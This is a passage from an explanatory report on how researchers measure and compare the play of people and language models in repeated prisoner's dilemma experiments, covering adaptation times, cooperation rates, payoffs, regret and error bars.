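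- Players may not report what they have picked up. In the experiments of Sobotka and colleagues, the models' stated estimates were less accurate than the internal ones in four comparisons out of five.

### Holding the new play

A quick reaction may also fade. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), 110 people and two small models chose 100 times between options whose odds never changed. In one task, the riskier option gained 1 point nine times out of ten and otherwise lost 10. Right after such a loss, the models nearly always avoided that option, but a round later the effect had almost disappeared. People who had just chosen the riskier option reacted less sharply, switching away from it after 33 per cent of losses and 22 per cent of gains.

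Forgetting the loss did little harm in that task because nothing had changed. After a real switch, though, a player like this would make the right move in the first possible round and the wrong one in the next. If only the first correct move counted, the player would appear to adapt perfectly.

The usual remedy is to require several correct moves in a row. For example, *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a poker program as having recovered from a change of opponent once its average advantage over a fixed baseline strategy has been positive for a set number of consecutive hands.

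The required number of consecutive correct moves has to be large enough to rule out luck. A player who decides by flipping a coin makes three correct moves in a row after 14 rounds on average, and five in a row after 62. But a player who has adapted to a constant defector may sensibly cooperate now and then to check whether it has changed back, and under a strict requirement this would reset the count. Allowing one exception in every ten rounds, for example, would avoid penalising such checks. A longer requirement also means that more games end before the player meets it, which is already a problem when games end at random.

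### Games that end before the player adapts

With a continuation probability of 0.95, only 60 per cent of games reach round 11. If the switch comes then, 23 per cent of those games end before round 16, because the chance of five further continuations is 0.95⁵, or 0.77. Average adaptation times of around five rounds, such as the one for people in the 2025 experiment, are about as long as this period.

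A game that ends before the player adapts is called censored. It shows only that the player needed more rounds than the game had, not that the player would never have adapted. Leaving out censored games makes players seem to adapt faster than they do, because slow players are the most likely to run out of rounds.

Leaving out players who never adapt is even more misleading. For example, if five of the ten players in one group adapt after 2 rounds and the other five after 6, the average is 4 rounds. If five of the ten players in a second group adapt after 2 rounds and the other five never adapt, averaging only those who adapted gives 2 rounds. The second group then looks twice as fast as the first, even though half its players never adapted.

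Counting each failure as the total number of rounds after the switch doesn't solve this, because the result then depends on when the experimenter stopped. If 20 rounds follow the switch, the second group's average is 11, and if 40 follow, it is 21.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they handle it with survival curves. For adaptation, the curve shows the share of players who have not yet adapted after each round. A game that ends before the player adapts counts until its last round and then drops out of the calculation.

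For example, suppose ten games reach the switch. Four players adapt after 2 rounds, which leaves 60 per cent yet to adapt. Two other games then end before their players adapt. Of the four players still going, two adapt after 5 rounds, which halves the remaining share to 30 per cent. The last two play five more rounds without adapting. The curve falls below 50 per cent at 5 rounds, so the median adaptation time is 5 rounds. The average for the six players who adapted is only 3 rounds.

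This calculation assumes that games end for reasons unrelated to the player's progress. This assumption holds when the computer ends games at random, but fails if frustrated people quit while they are losing.

The median alone does not show how many players failed to adapt. In both groups of ten above, half the players had adapted after 2 rounds. The groups differ only later, when one curve falls to zero and the other stays at 50 per cent. Researchers should therefore report the share of players who had not adapted by the end, along with the median and the curve.

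Players who never adapt are not rare. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur, a language model that other researchers had trained on people's choices in 160 experiments. In a 100-trial task, one option was rewarded 80 per cent of the time until trial 50 and 20 per cent of the time after that. Averaged over 32 runs, Centaur shifted weakly towards the other option, which looked like slow learning, but some runs stuck with the old option to the end and others wavered between the two.

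Similarly, DeepSeek V4 Pro in Ye's experiment tended to use the reliable tools either nearly all the time or hardly at all within a run, so its average of around 50 per cent described few of the runs.

The best protection is to have enough rounds after the switch. Experimenters can do this and still keep a random ending by having everyone play a fixed block of rounds and revealing only afterwards which round was the last to count for points. Players then face the same uncertainty about when the game ends, and the researchers see every player's choices for the whole block.

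## Cooperation rate

A cooperation rate is the share of a player's moves that are cooperative over a stated set of rounds. Researchers calculate it the same way for people and models, but it leaves out when the player cooperated and what the opponent had just done, so players who behave very differently can have the same rate.

### Three ways to reach 50 per cent

Suppose three players each cooperate in half the rounds of a 20-round game. The first defects in round 1 against tit-for-tat and then copies its partner's last move, so the two take turns defecting until the end. The second cooperates through round 10, when its partner first defects, and then defects from round 11 on. The third flips a coin each round and happens to cooperate in ten.

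The table shows how often each would cooperate in the first round and after each outcome of the previous round. The player's own move comes first, so CD means the player cooperated and the partner defected. A dash marks an outcome that never arises.

| Player | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defects, then copies** | 0% | – | 0% | 100% | – |
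| **Cooperates until betrayed** | 100% | 100% | 0% | – | 0% |
| **Flips a coin** | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A higher cooperation rate can mean worse play. Against an opponent that always defects, each cooperative move loses a point. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, the model cooperated 66.8 per cent of the time and people 62.3 per cent, but readers can't tell who played better without knowing which strategy the opponent switched to.

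### Cooperation after each outcome

The columns of the table are more informative than the overall rate. First-move cooperation is the only measure that the opponent's play in that game can't have influenced. Cooperation after CC shows whether a player sustains mutual cooperation, and cooperation after CD shows whether it forgives a defection. Cooperation after DC shows whether a player stops after exploiting its partner, and cooperation after DD shows whether it tries to escape mutual defection.

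The programmed strategies cooperate after different outcomes of the previous round. With the player's own move listed first, tit-for-tat cooperates after CC and DC, grim trigger only after CC, and win-stay-lose-shift after CC and DD.

After the first round, the overall rate is an average of the four conditional rates, weighted by how often each outcome occurs. A player can therefore have a high rate with one partner and a low rate with another, even if they respond to each outcome in the same way. Researchers should also report the number of times each outcome occurred, because a player who forgave one of two betrayals has a rate of 50 per cent, but two cases are very little evidence.

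Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues used this approach with people in *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* (2022). Participants played 100 rounds with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In one group, 92 people kept the same partner throughout, and in the other, 96 changed partners every round.

The people with fixed partners cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers sorted them by the outcomes they had experienced, 30 had mostly cooperated with their partner, 30 had mostly been stuck in mutual defection, and 32 had a mixture. The average describes at least the first two groups poorly.

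The cooperation rate also depends on which rounds are counted. Participants spent much of the first 25 rounds trying things out. Two of them then defected against each other for 50 rounds before cooperating in the last 25. A ten-round experiment would have measured how people explore the game rather than how they play once they settle into it.

When the opponent switches strategy once, researchers need the cooperation rates before and after the switch, and the rates for the same rounds in games without a switch. If cooperation falls from 80 to 50 per cent in games with a switch and from 80 to 70 per cent in games without one, the switch accounts for only 20 of the 30 percentage points.

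### Estimating strategies from moves

Researchers can also work backwards from the moves to the strategies that probably produced them. The usual technique is the strategy frequency estimation method, which Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. It has four steps:

1. List the candidate strategies, such as always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger.
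2. Assume that each player follows one of them for the whole game but sometimes slips. The chance of making the move that the strategy prescribes, σ, is the same for everyone and in every round.
3. For each player and each candidate, count the moves that match the strategy (m) and those that don't (n). If the player was following that strategy, the probability of these moves is σᵐ(1 − σ)ⁿ.
4. Search for the value of σ and the population share of each strategy that together make everybody's moves most likely.

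For example, suppose nine of a player's ten moves match tit-for-tat and seven match grim trigger. If σ is 0.9, the probability of these moves is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or 0.039, under tit-for-tat and 0.9⁷ × 0.1³, or 0.0005, under grim trigger. The moves are 81 times as likely under tit-for-tat, so this player raises the estimated share of tit-for-tat in the population.

In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), Dal Bó and Fréchette had human participants state their strategies, and most chose always defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger. They also found that, under certain conditions, statistical methods could recover the strategies fairly well from the moves alone.

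The answer depends on the list of candidate strategies, though, and a list drawn up for people can describe a program poorly. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to people and to programs that learn by trial and error. With a list of 25 strategies, the estimate of σ for the programs was 0.99 in the game most favourable to cooperation. When the researchers allowed only the strategies that people commonly used in that game, the estimate fell to 0.65, not far above the 0.5 of a coin flip.

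When almost everyone cooperates, the method can't distinguish tit-for-tat or grim trigger from always cooperate. Anwar and Georgalos had this problem with people who played against GPT-5.2. In the version most favourable to cooperation, Kasberger and colleagues' human players cooperated 88 per cent of the time. The estimated share of tit-for-tat was 24 per cent, but this was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

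One solution is to cause defections deliberately. Kasberger and colleagues made trained programs play 50 more rounds, forced one program in each pair to depart from its strategy in three of those rounds, and analysed only the other program's moves. Researchers can't force a person to defect, but they can have a programmed opponent defect in randomly chosen rounds.

### Asking models about every outcome

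With a language model, researchers can skip the estimation and describe each outcome in the prompt. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) did this in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. In the prompt, they labelled the moves L and R and gave payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but never named the game. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round, and 50 times after each of the four outcomes.

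| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% |
| **GPT-4o** | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% |

GPT-4o's answers matched grim trigger exactly, and Gemini's were close to win-stay-lose-shift. The fifth model, GPT-5, fell between win-stay-lose-shift and Claude's pattern, cooperating 54 per cent of the time after DC.

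When the models played one another and were told that a game would last at least ten rounds, all five cooperated in every round, a cooperation rate of 100 per cent. Their answers imply very different play against a constant defector. Over 20 rounds, GPT-4o would cooperate once, a rate of 5 per cent. Claude would return to cooperation after every round of mutual defection and so cooperate half the time. The defector would then score 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, an average of 3, the same as under steady mutual cooperation.

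Pal and colleagues also varied how long the game was likely to last, using continuation probabilities of 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. As the expected length fell, Gemini cooperated less in the first round and after CC, and GPT-5 cooperated less after DC and DD. Claude and Llama gave the same answers at all four probabilities. That isn't necessarily a mistake at the three higher ones, because steady cooperation is still the best response to tit-for-tat at 0.8, though it no longer is at 0.5.

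The researchers then kept the reward for mutual cooperation at 10 points and raised the gain from defecting, which was the same whatever the other player did, in steps from 0 to 10 points. GPT-5 cooperated less as this gain grew and almost always defected when the gain reached 10 points. Claude kept to the same pattern until the last step, when it switched to tit-for-tat. Llama still cooperated in the first round and after both players had cooperated, but it cooperated less after both had defected. Its overall cooperation rate would therefore not have changed if it had met only cooperative partners.

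### Level and responsiveness

These experiments measure both the level of cooperation in a given condition and its responsiveness, which is how much that level shifts when the payoffs, the expected length of the game or the partner changes. People and models can match on one measure and differ widely on the other.

People's cooperation responds to incentives. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from many experiments and found that people cooperate more often when self-interested players could, in theory, sustain cooperation.

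Kasberger and colleagues tested people and learning programs in twelve versions of the game, combining three rewards for mutual cooperation with four continuation probabilities. The other payoffs were 50, 25 and 12. The researchers ran new experiments with 240 people for four versions and took the human data for the other eight from earlier studies. Each cell below gives people's cooperation rate, then the programs' rate.

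| Continuation probability | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.50** | 8% / 0% | 21% / 0% | 45% / 3% |
| **0.75** | 19% / 0% | 60% / 0% | 68% / 31% |
| **0.90** | 36% / 9% | 80% / 39% | 89% / 66% |
| **0.95** | 52% / 38% | 83% / 55% | 88% / 60% |

People cooperated more than the language models in all twelve versions of the game, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. But both groups responded to incentives in broadly the same way, cooperating more as the reward and the expected length of the game increased.

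The programs use Q-learning rather than a language model. Each program keeps a table of the estimated long-run payoff of each move after each outcome, updates one entry after every round, and occasionally tries a random move. Each pair trained until neither program had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or until a billion rounds had passed. The programs start with no knowledge of the game and have never processed text about it, so these results don't predict how a chatbot would play.

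The ranking also depends on how many random moves the programs try in training. Programs that tried many more of them cooperated 2 to 4 percentage points more than people in the two versions of the game with a continuation probability of 0.95 and a reward of 40 or 48. In most other versions, the extra random moves left the programs' cooperation unchanged or lowered it.

The two groups also used different strategies to cooperate. People mostly used tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The programs often learned win-stay-lose-shift, or a strategy that cooperates only after both players have defected. Two programs that use this second strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which is another way to reach a cooperation rate of 50 per cent. More programs learned to alternate when the continuation probability rose to 0.95, which helps explain why their cooperation rate at R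 = 48 fell from 66 to 60 per cent.

The six language models tested by Zheng and colleagues cooperated, on average, almost exactly as often as people at a continuation probability of 0.75. This match was a coincidence, since the individual models' cooperation rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 to 98.7 per cent for Claude 3.5. The models also responded far less than people to changes in the continuation probability.

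Gao and Raffo compared five small open models with the people in the experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues. People's cooperation dropped from 56.1 per cent with fixed partners to 28.5 per cent with changing ones. That makes sense, because a partner who is about to leave can't repay cooperation later. The models barely responded, or responded in the opposite direction:

- Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both conditions.
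- Gemma went from 93 to 88 per cent, and Falcon stayed above 87 per cent.
- Phi cooperated more with changing partners, rising from 28 to 50 per cent, and Llama 3.1 also cooperated more with them.

The evidence is limited. Gao and Raffo appear to have run a single 100-round game per model and condition, leaving independent repeats to future work, so Phi's rise could be luck. The human and model conditions also weren't quite comparable, because people changed partners among themselves, while each model in the "changing partners" condition played an agent with no memory.

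Qwen cooperated in every round and earned exactly 300 points in each game, or 3 a round. This score is possible only if its partner also cooperated every time. Qwen never faced a defection, so the games don't test whether it would have tolerated one.

### From cooperating more to being more cooperative

A model can cooperate more than people for reasons other than a more cooperative disposition, meaning a lasting tendency that would carry over to new partners and situations.

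A player who doesn't understand the rules and picks at random cooperates half the time, which is too often in a one-round game and too rarely in a long one. Duffy and colleagues note that people make both errors. Confusion among the human players could therefore make a model look uncooperative by comparison in one-round games and generous in long ones.

Models may also misunderstand the game. When Pal and colleagues announced that a game would last exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last round. The other four models' cooperation may reflect kindness or a failure to account for the game ending. Researchers could test for confusion by asking each model which move would earn it more in round ten. If a model answers correctly and still cooperates, misreading the game does not explain its choice.

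Another possibility is that models reproduce the published solutions to well-known games. Teo (2026) argues this in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, and contrasts models with people, who have to work out their moves with limited mental resources. The argument is theoretical, and one result in Teo's survey fits it poorly. The textbook answer for a single round is to defect, but GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time in a study by Brookins and DeBacker, compared with 37 per cent for people.

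Imitation is a better explanation in repeated games, because so much writing about them praises tit-for-tat. But most of Gao and Raffo's models cooperated far more than people even though the prompt never named the game, so the name alone can't explain the difference. Teo suggests testing whether a model plays the same way when the game is paraphrased.

The absence of stakes is harder to rule out as an explanation, because only people can lose money by cooperating. Researchers can instead have some people play only for points. If these people cooperate about as much as the model, and paid people cooperate less, the model's lack of a financial stake may explain the gap.

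A disposition should also persist when the instructions change slightly. Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to their neutral prompt. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost every time, even though Claude had cooperated in the same way across nearly all the payoffs under the neutral prompt. GPT-5 and Llama remained conditional cooperators. For the three models that switched, the high cooperation rate under the neutral prompt may mostly reflect the goal they default to when none is stated. But Gao and Raffo also told their models to maximise their total points, and Qwen, Gemma and Falcon almost always cooperated.

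## Payoff

Payoff looks like the easiest of the three measures to compare, because the referee adds up the points anyway. But researchers report it in several forms, which can rank the same players differently:

- *own payoff*, the points a player earns, as a total or an average per round
- *joint payoff*, both players' points added together
- *margin*, the player's points minus the opponent's
- *games won*, the number of games in which the margin is positive.

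The table shows four ways to play 50 rounds against tit-for-tat.

| Player | Own payoff | Opponent's payoff | Joint payoff | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates throughout** | 150 | 150 | 300 | 0 |
| **Defects only in the last round** | 152 | 147 | 299 | +5 |
| **Alternates, defecting first** | 125 | 125 | 250 | 0 |
| **Defects throughout** | 54 | 49 | 103 | +5 |

A player who always defects earns about a third as many points as one who defects once, at the end, but does just as well when judged by score margin or games won.

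Tit-for-tat, by contrast, can never outscore its opponent. A player gains on an opponent only by defecting while the other cooperates, and tit-for-tat defects only after the opponent has. Whenever the opponent starts defecting, tit-for-tat falls 5 points behind, and it gets those points back only when the opponent returns to cooperation, so it finishes every game level or 5 points behind. Yet two tit-for-tat players earn 150 points each over 50 rounds, while two constant defectors, who never lose a game to anyone, earn 50 each.

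Margin is a safer measure when one player's gain is always the other's loss. Zheng and colleagues also had models play rock-paper-scissors against two programs, and compared them with people who had faced the same programs in a 2021 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The two players' payoffs always added up to 4 points a round, so a bigger margin over the same number of rounds always meant a bigger payoff for the player. People beat one program by an average of 24.7 points, while the models lost to it by 15.6. Against the other, the models won by 14.6 points and people by 6.3.

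Counting wins can mislead even in rock-paper-scissors. In this version, rock beats scissors by 4 points to 0, while the other wins are 3 to 1. Against the program that beat the models, GPT-4o and o1 each lost about six more rounds than they won, but GPT-4o finished 23 points behind and o1 only 8.

Players who try to win may also earn less. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes 49-round prisoner's dilemmas in which some people could earn a €10 bonus for outscoring their partners. Those who did so earned less from the game itself than more generous players in games without a bonus, and their approach was profitable only because of the bonus.

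A player that cares about the joint payoff can even earn more itself. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated pairs of learners that adjusted their strategies in small steps. When both learners accepted only changes that raised their own payoff, about 6 per cent of pairs ended up cooperating. When one learner aimed for a high joint payoff and a small gap between the two players' payoffs, most pairs ended up cooperating. A player's own payoff is still the natural measure of how well it did for itself, whatever it was aiming for.

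### A switch halfway through

Suppose an opponent plays tit-for-tat for 25 rounds and then defects for 25. The first row below shows the highest payoff possible for a player who knows about the switch in advance.

| Player | Rounds 1–25 | Rounds 26–50 | Total | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best play in hindsight** | 77 | 25 | 102 | +5 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 75 | 24 | 99 | −5 |
| **Cooperates until round 30, then defects** | 75 | 20 | 95 | −25 |
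| **Always cooperates** | 75 | 0 | 75 | −125 |
| **Always defects** | 29 | 25 | 54 | +5 |

The best play is to cooperate for 24 rounds and defect from round 25 on. Defecting in round 25 earns 5 points and does not reduce later payoffs, because the opponent is about to defect anyway.

Adapting quickly makes little difference to the score in this game. A player loses 1 point for each extra round of cooperation after the switch, so tit-for-tat, which cooperates for one round after it, earns only 4 points more than a player who cooperates for five. Cooperating rather than defecting before the switch is worth 46 points (75 versus 29). The constant defector is already playing the best response when the switch comes and wins the game, but earns 21 points less than the player who never adapts.

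A player loses more by adapting late when a constant defector becomes a reciprocator. If the opponent defects for 25 rounds and then plays tit-for-tat, a player who has been defecting must cooperate once for 0 points to start mutual cooperation. After that, each round is worth 3 points instead of 1, so the player loses 2 points for every round of delay. A player who never tries cooperating earns 25 points after the switch but could have earned 74.

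### Regret

The maximum score depends on the opponent. Over 50 rounds, a player can earn at most 50 points against a constant defector and 250 against a constant cooperator. A player who earns 150 against the cooperator has therefore missed 100 points, even though 150 is three times the best possible score against the defector.

Regret corrects for this by subtracting what the player earned from what the best response would have earned. In the first switching game, regret is 3 points for tit-for-tat, 7 for the player who adapts after five rounds, 27 for the constant cooperator and 48 for the constant defector.

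A regret calculation has to allow for the opponent's reactions. External regret, the standard version in machine learning, assumes that the opponent would have made the same moves whatever the player did. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption works badly for two tit-for-tat players who cooperate throughout. If the opponent's cooperation is taken for granted, constant defection appears to earn 2 more points per round, or 100 points of regret over 50 rounds.

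In reality the opponent would retaliate. Liu and colleagues prove that the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, so the true regret is 2 points for the whole game. Regret that includes the opponent's reactions is called policy regret, and *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) describes it as the natural benchmark for opponents that adapt. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, 2018) shows that in some settings any play that does well on one measure must do badly on the other, so the choice of measure can reverse a ranking.

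Zero regret is often an unrealistic standard, because the best response in hindsight uses information that the player didn't have. Tit-for-tat has 3 points of regret because it cooperated in rounds 25 and 26. Only a player who knew or guessed that the switch was coming could have avoided both mistakes.

Some opponents also punish a player's first move for the rest of the game. Liu and colleagues construct one that either copies the player's first move forever or does the opposite forever, and the player has to move before finding out which. High regret against such an opponent may just reflect bad luck, so researchers can also report regret from the switch onwards, taking the player's position at that point as given. On that measure, the constant defector's regret falls from 48 to 0.

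Nobody can work out the exact best response to an AI opponent. Researchers can instead have several simple strategies play many games against it and use the highest average payoff as a benchmark. This benchmark is a lower limit on the best possible average payoff, so a good player may beat it and have negative regret.

### Extortionate and generous opponents

Experiments with two unusual kinds of program show how much an opponent can affect a player's payoff. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies that fix the relationship between the two players' average scores in a long game, however the other player behaves. Some of these are extortionate. The strong version used in later experiments defects in the first round and then reacts to the previous one:

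- After mutual cooperation, it cooperates 69.2 per cent of the time.
- After defecting on a cooperator, it cooperates 53.8 per cent of the time.
- After any defection by the other player, it defects.

With these probabilities, the program's average score exceeds the 1-point payoff for mutual defection by three times as much as the other player's does. The other player still does best by always cooperating, but then earns about 1.91 points a round while the program earns 3.73. A generous program from the same family starts by cooperating, never defects after mutual cooperation and sometimes cooperates after the other player defects. If the other player always cooperates with this program, both earn 3 points a round.

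In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 biology students each play 60 rounds against strong or mild versions of these extortionate and generous programs. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, and the students didn't know whether they were facing a person or a computer. They cooperated 34.2 per cent of the time with the extortionate programs and 67.7 per cent with the generous ones. The extortionate programs outscored their opponents but earned less than the generous programs, which did not outscore theirs.

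Each 10-point drop in the students' cooperation rate against strong extortion cost them about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the students' refusal to cooperate as punishment for unfairness, and more than half of the students said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that learning to maximise one's own payoff couldn't explain how people played when payoff and fairness conflicted.

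Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the experiment with 256 students and the two strong programs. They varied the number of rounds, 60 or 500, and whether students knew they were playing a computer. Extortion earned more than generosity only in the 500-round games where students knew this. In those games, students cooperated at similar rates with both programs, 68.4 per cent with the extortionate one and 64.5 per cent with the generous one.

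The table compares points per round in those long games and in the 2014 experiment's games with the strong programs. People's 2014 payoffs come from their average earnings minus a €10 participation fee, and their 2016 payoffs come from the relationship the programs enforce. The regret column uses the long-game maximum of 1.91 or 3 points.

| Experiment | Program | Program's payoff | People's payoff | Joint payoff | People's regret |
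|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hilbe and colleagues** | Extortionate | 1.92 | 1.28 | 3.20 | 0.63 |
| **Hilbe and colleagues** | Generous | 2.37 | 2.80 | 5.17 | 0.20 |
| **Wang and colleagues** | Extortionate | 2.94 | 1.65 | 4.59 | 0.26 |
| **Wang and colleagues** | Generous | 2.26 | 2.75 | 5.02 | 0.25 |

In the 2016 games, people earned 1.1 points a round more against the generous program than against the extortionate one, but their regret was almost the same against both, so the difference in earnings came from the opponents. If a person had played the extortionate program and a language model the generous one, their raw payoffs would make the model look like a far better player.

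Regret does not show why a player gave up points, though. The students in 2014 gave up more points against extortion at least partly because they objected to it. A model with lower regret in the same game might be better at working out the opponent's rule, or it might give less weight to fairness.

### Slips and strategic errors

Players also lose points by accident. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, distinguish two kinds of mistake in carrying out a strategy. In an action error, a tit-for-tat player means to cooperate but presses the wrong button. In a transition error, the player loses track of the game, for example by misremembering the partner's last move as a defection, and then retaliates on purpose. Duffy and colleagues largely ruled out transition errors by displaying the computer's next move.

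How much a mistake lowers a player's payoff depends on the opponent. Suppose a player who has been cooperating defects by accident in round 10 of 50. Against tit-for-tat, the player loses only 1 point if they return to cooperation at once. Against grim trigger, they lose 78 points, even if they defect from then on to limit the damage. Two players with the same error rate can therefore have very different regret.

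Proto and colleagues had people play a series of repeated games with partners of similar intelligence, and estimated each person's strategy and errors from their moves. In *Rationality and Cooperation* (2026), Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos used the same method but grouped 256 people by how consistent their choices were in a separate task, where they divided points between two accounts. The table gives the estimated error rates. Those for the 2026 experiment come from the second half of each session.

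| Group | Action errors | Transition errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher intelligence** | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| **Lower intelligence** | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| **Most consistent quarter** | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| **Other three quarters** | 8.5% | 3.8% |

With payoffs of 50, 48, 25 and 12, the most consistent quarter of players earned about 5 points a round more than the rest and cooperated 21 percentage points more often. The groups did not differ clearly in their first move, so the gap developed during play. Action errors fell much more with practice than transition errors did, dropping from 8.5 to 2.4 per cent in the most consistent quarter and from 12.5 to 8.5 per cent in the rest.

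Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues conclude that consistency reduces action errors, while intelligence mainly reduces transition errors. The figures don't support such a clear division. In the earlier experiment, the intelligence groups differed more in action errors than in transition errors, and in the later one, the more consistent group also made significantly fewer transition errors.

These errors do not explain the whole difference in earnings. People played with others from their own group, so their partners' mistakes also hurt their earnings. A player can also earn less by following a poor strategy without error. In the second half of the 2026 experiment, constant defection best described 40 per cent of play in the less consistent groups and 15 per cent in the most consistent one.

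Some people may choose a simple strategy to save effort. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues cite an experiment by Guan and Oprea in which people often gave up as much as 44 per cent of their potential earnings to avoid following complicated rules.

Researchers can look for the cause of a language model's lost points by repeating the same prompt and quizzing the model on the game's history. If it reads the history correctly and nearly always chooses the same move, an occasional different move is probably a slip caused by random sampling. If it gets the history wrong, it is failing to keep track of the game. If it understands the history and consistently chooses a losing move, its strategy is at fault, unless it is pursuing a goal other than points. People can take the same quiz, and asking them to confirm each move would catch some of their slips.

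### Payoffs above the maximum

Payoffs and cooperation rates also constrain each other, which makes it possible to check the results of Singh and colleagues. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a cooperative move earns at most 3 points and a defection at most 5. A player who cooperates in a share c of rounds can therefore average no more than

3c + 5(1 − c) = 5 − 2c

points a round. Reaching this maximum requires an opponent that cooperates every time, however often the player defects. The same limit applies to the average of a group whose members all play the same number of rounds.

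| Opponent | Player | Cooperation rate | Highest possible payoff | Reported payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed-strategy** | People | 78.5% | 3.43 | 4.12 |
| **Fixed-strategy** | AI | 81.4% | 3.37 | 4.25 |
| **Single-switch** | People | 62.3% | 3.75 | 3.76 |
| **Single-switch** | AI | 66.8% | 3.66 | 4.01 |
| **AI** | People | 69.1% | 3.62 | 3.95 |

Four of the five payoffs exceed the maximum possible if both columns describe the same rounds, and the fifth equals it to within rounding. The small sample can't explain this, because the maximum applies to the moves these players actually made.

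A different payoff scale could make all five results possible. If the temptation payoff was still 5, mutual cooperation would have to be worth at least 4.08 points. But Singh and colleagues state that they used the standard payoffs, with 3 for mutual cooperation.

The payoffs might instead cover the whole game, while the cooperation rates cover only the rounds after the switch. If the switch came halfway through, the model would have needed at least 4.36 points a round in the first half to average 4.01 overall against the single-switch opponent. To score that much, it would have had to cooperate less than a third of the time with an opponent that always cooperated, then cooperate twice as often after the switch. Against the fixed-strategy opponent, it would have needed 5.13 points a round in the first half, which is more than the maximum possible payoff for a round.

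The figures also don't fit if the researchers accidentally reported the opponents' payoffs. An opponent can earn at most 5 points when the player cooperates and 1 when the player defects, so its average payoff can be at most 1 + 4c, where c is the player's cooperation rate. Three of the five payoffs also exceed that limit. The most likely explanations are an error in the table or a payoff measure that the researchers don't describe. Either way, the model's lead of 0.25 points over people against the single-switch opponent is not good evidence that it played better.

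The model's faster adaptation would not explain that lead even if the payoffs were correct. Adapting 1.7 rounds sooner gains 1.7 points when the opponent switches from tit-for-tat to constant defection, and 3.4 points when the switch goes the other way. That averages 0.07 or 0.14 points a round over the 25 rounds after the switch, and half as much over the whole game. Speed alone could produce a lead of 0.25 only if the payoffs covered about 7 rounds in the first case or 14 in the second. In a longer game, most of the lead would have to come from how the players behaved before the switch or after they had adapted.

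## Means, spread and sample size

Singh and colleagues reported that people took 5.4 ± 1.1 rounds to adapt to the single-switch opponent, while the model took 3.7 ± 0.6. They don't explain the "±", but readers can work out how strong the evidence would be under each possible meaning, and how much a sample of ten can show about people in general.

### Standard deviation and standard error

A standard deviation measures how far individual people or runs typically lie from their average. A standard error measures how far the average itself would typically move if researchers repeated the experiment with new people or runs. For n independent people,

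standard error = standard deviation / √n

If ten people's cooperation rates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the standard error of their average is 30 / √10, or 9.5 points. With 1,000 people, the standard error would fall to about 1 point, but the standard deviation would still be about 30 points because people would differ from one another as much as before.

A "±" can also mark a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated to contain the true average in 95 per cent of repetitions of the study. In large samples, the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this formula for tests of language models. With ten people, the multiplier should be 2.26, because such a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

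Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against using the large-sample formula with fewer than a few hundred data points. In their simulated tests with right-or-wrong answers, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true score only 92.5 per cent of the time, even with 100 answers. When everyone does the same thing, the formula gives a standard error of zero. If all ten people cooperate in round 1, for example, it treats the result as if nobody would ever defect in that round. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, gives a cooperation rate of 72 to 100 per cent for the same data.

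Under the NeurIPS checklist, the form attached to the preprint, researchers should state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) does this in one sentence, which says that all its "±" values are standard deviations across random seeds. But Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, examined about 100,000 published test results for AI models and found that 96.5 per cent lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them.

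### Runs are not participants

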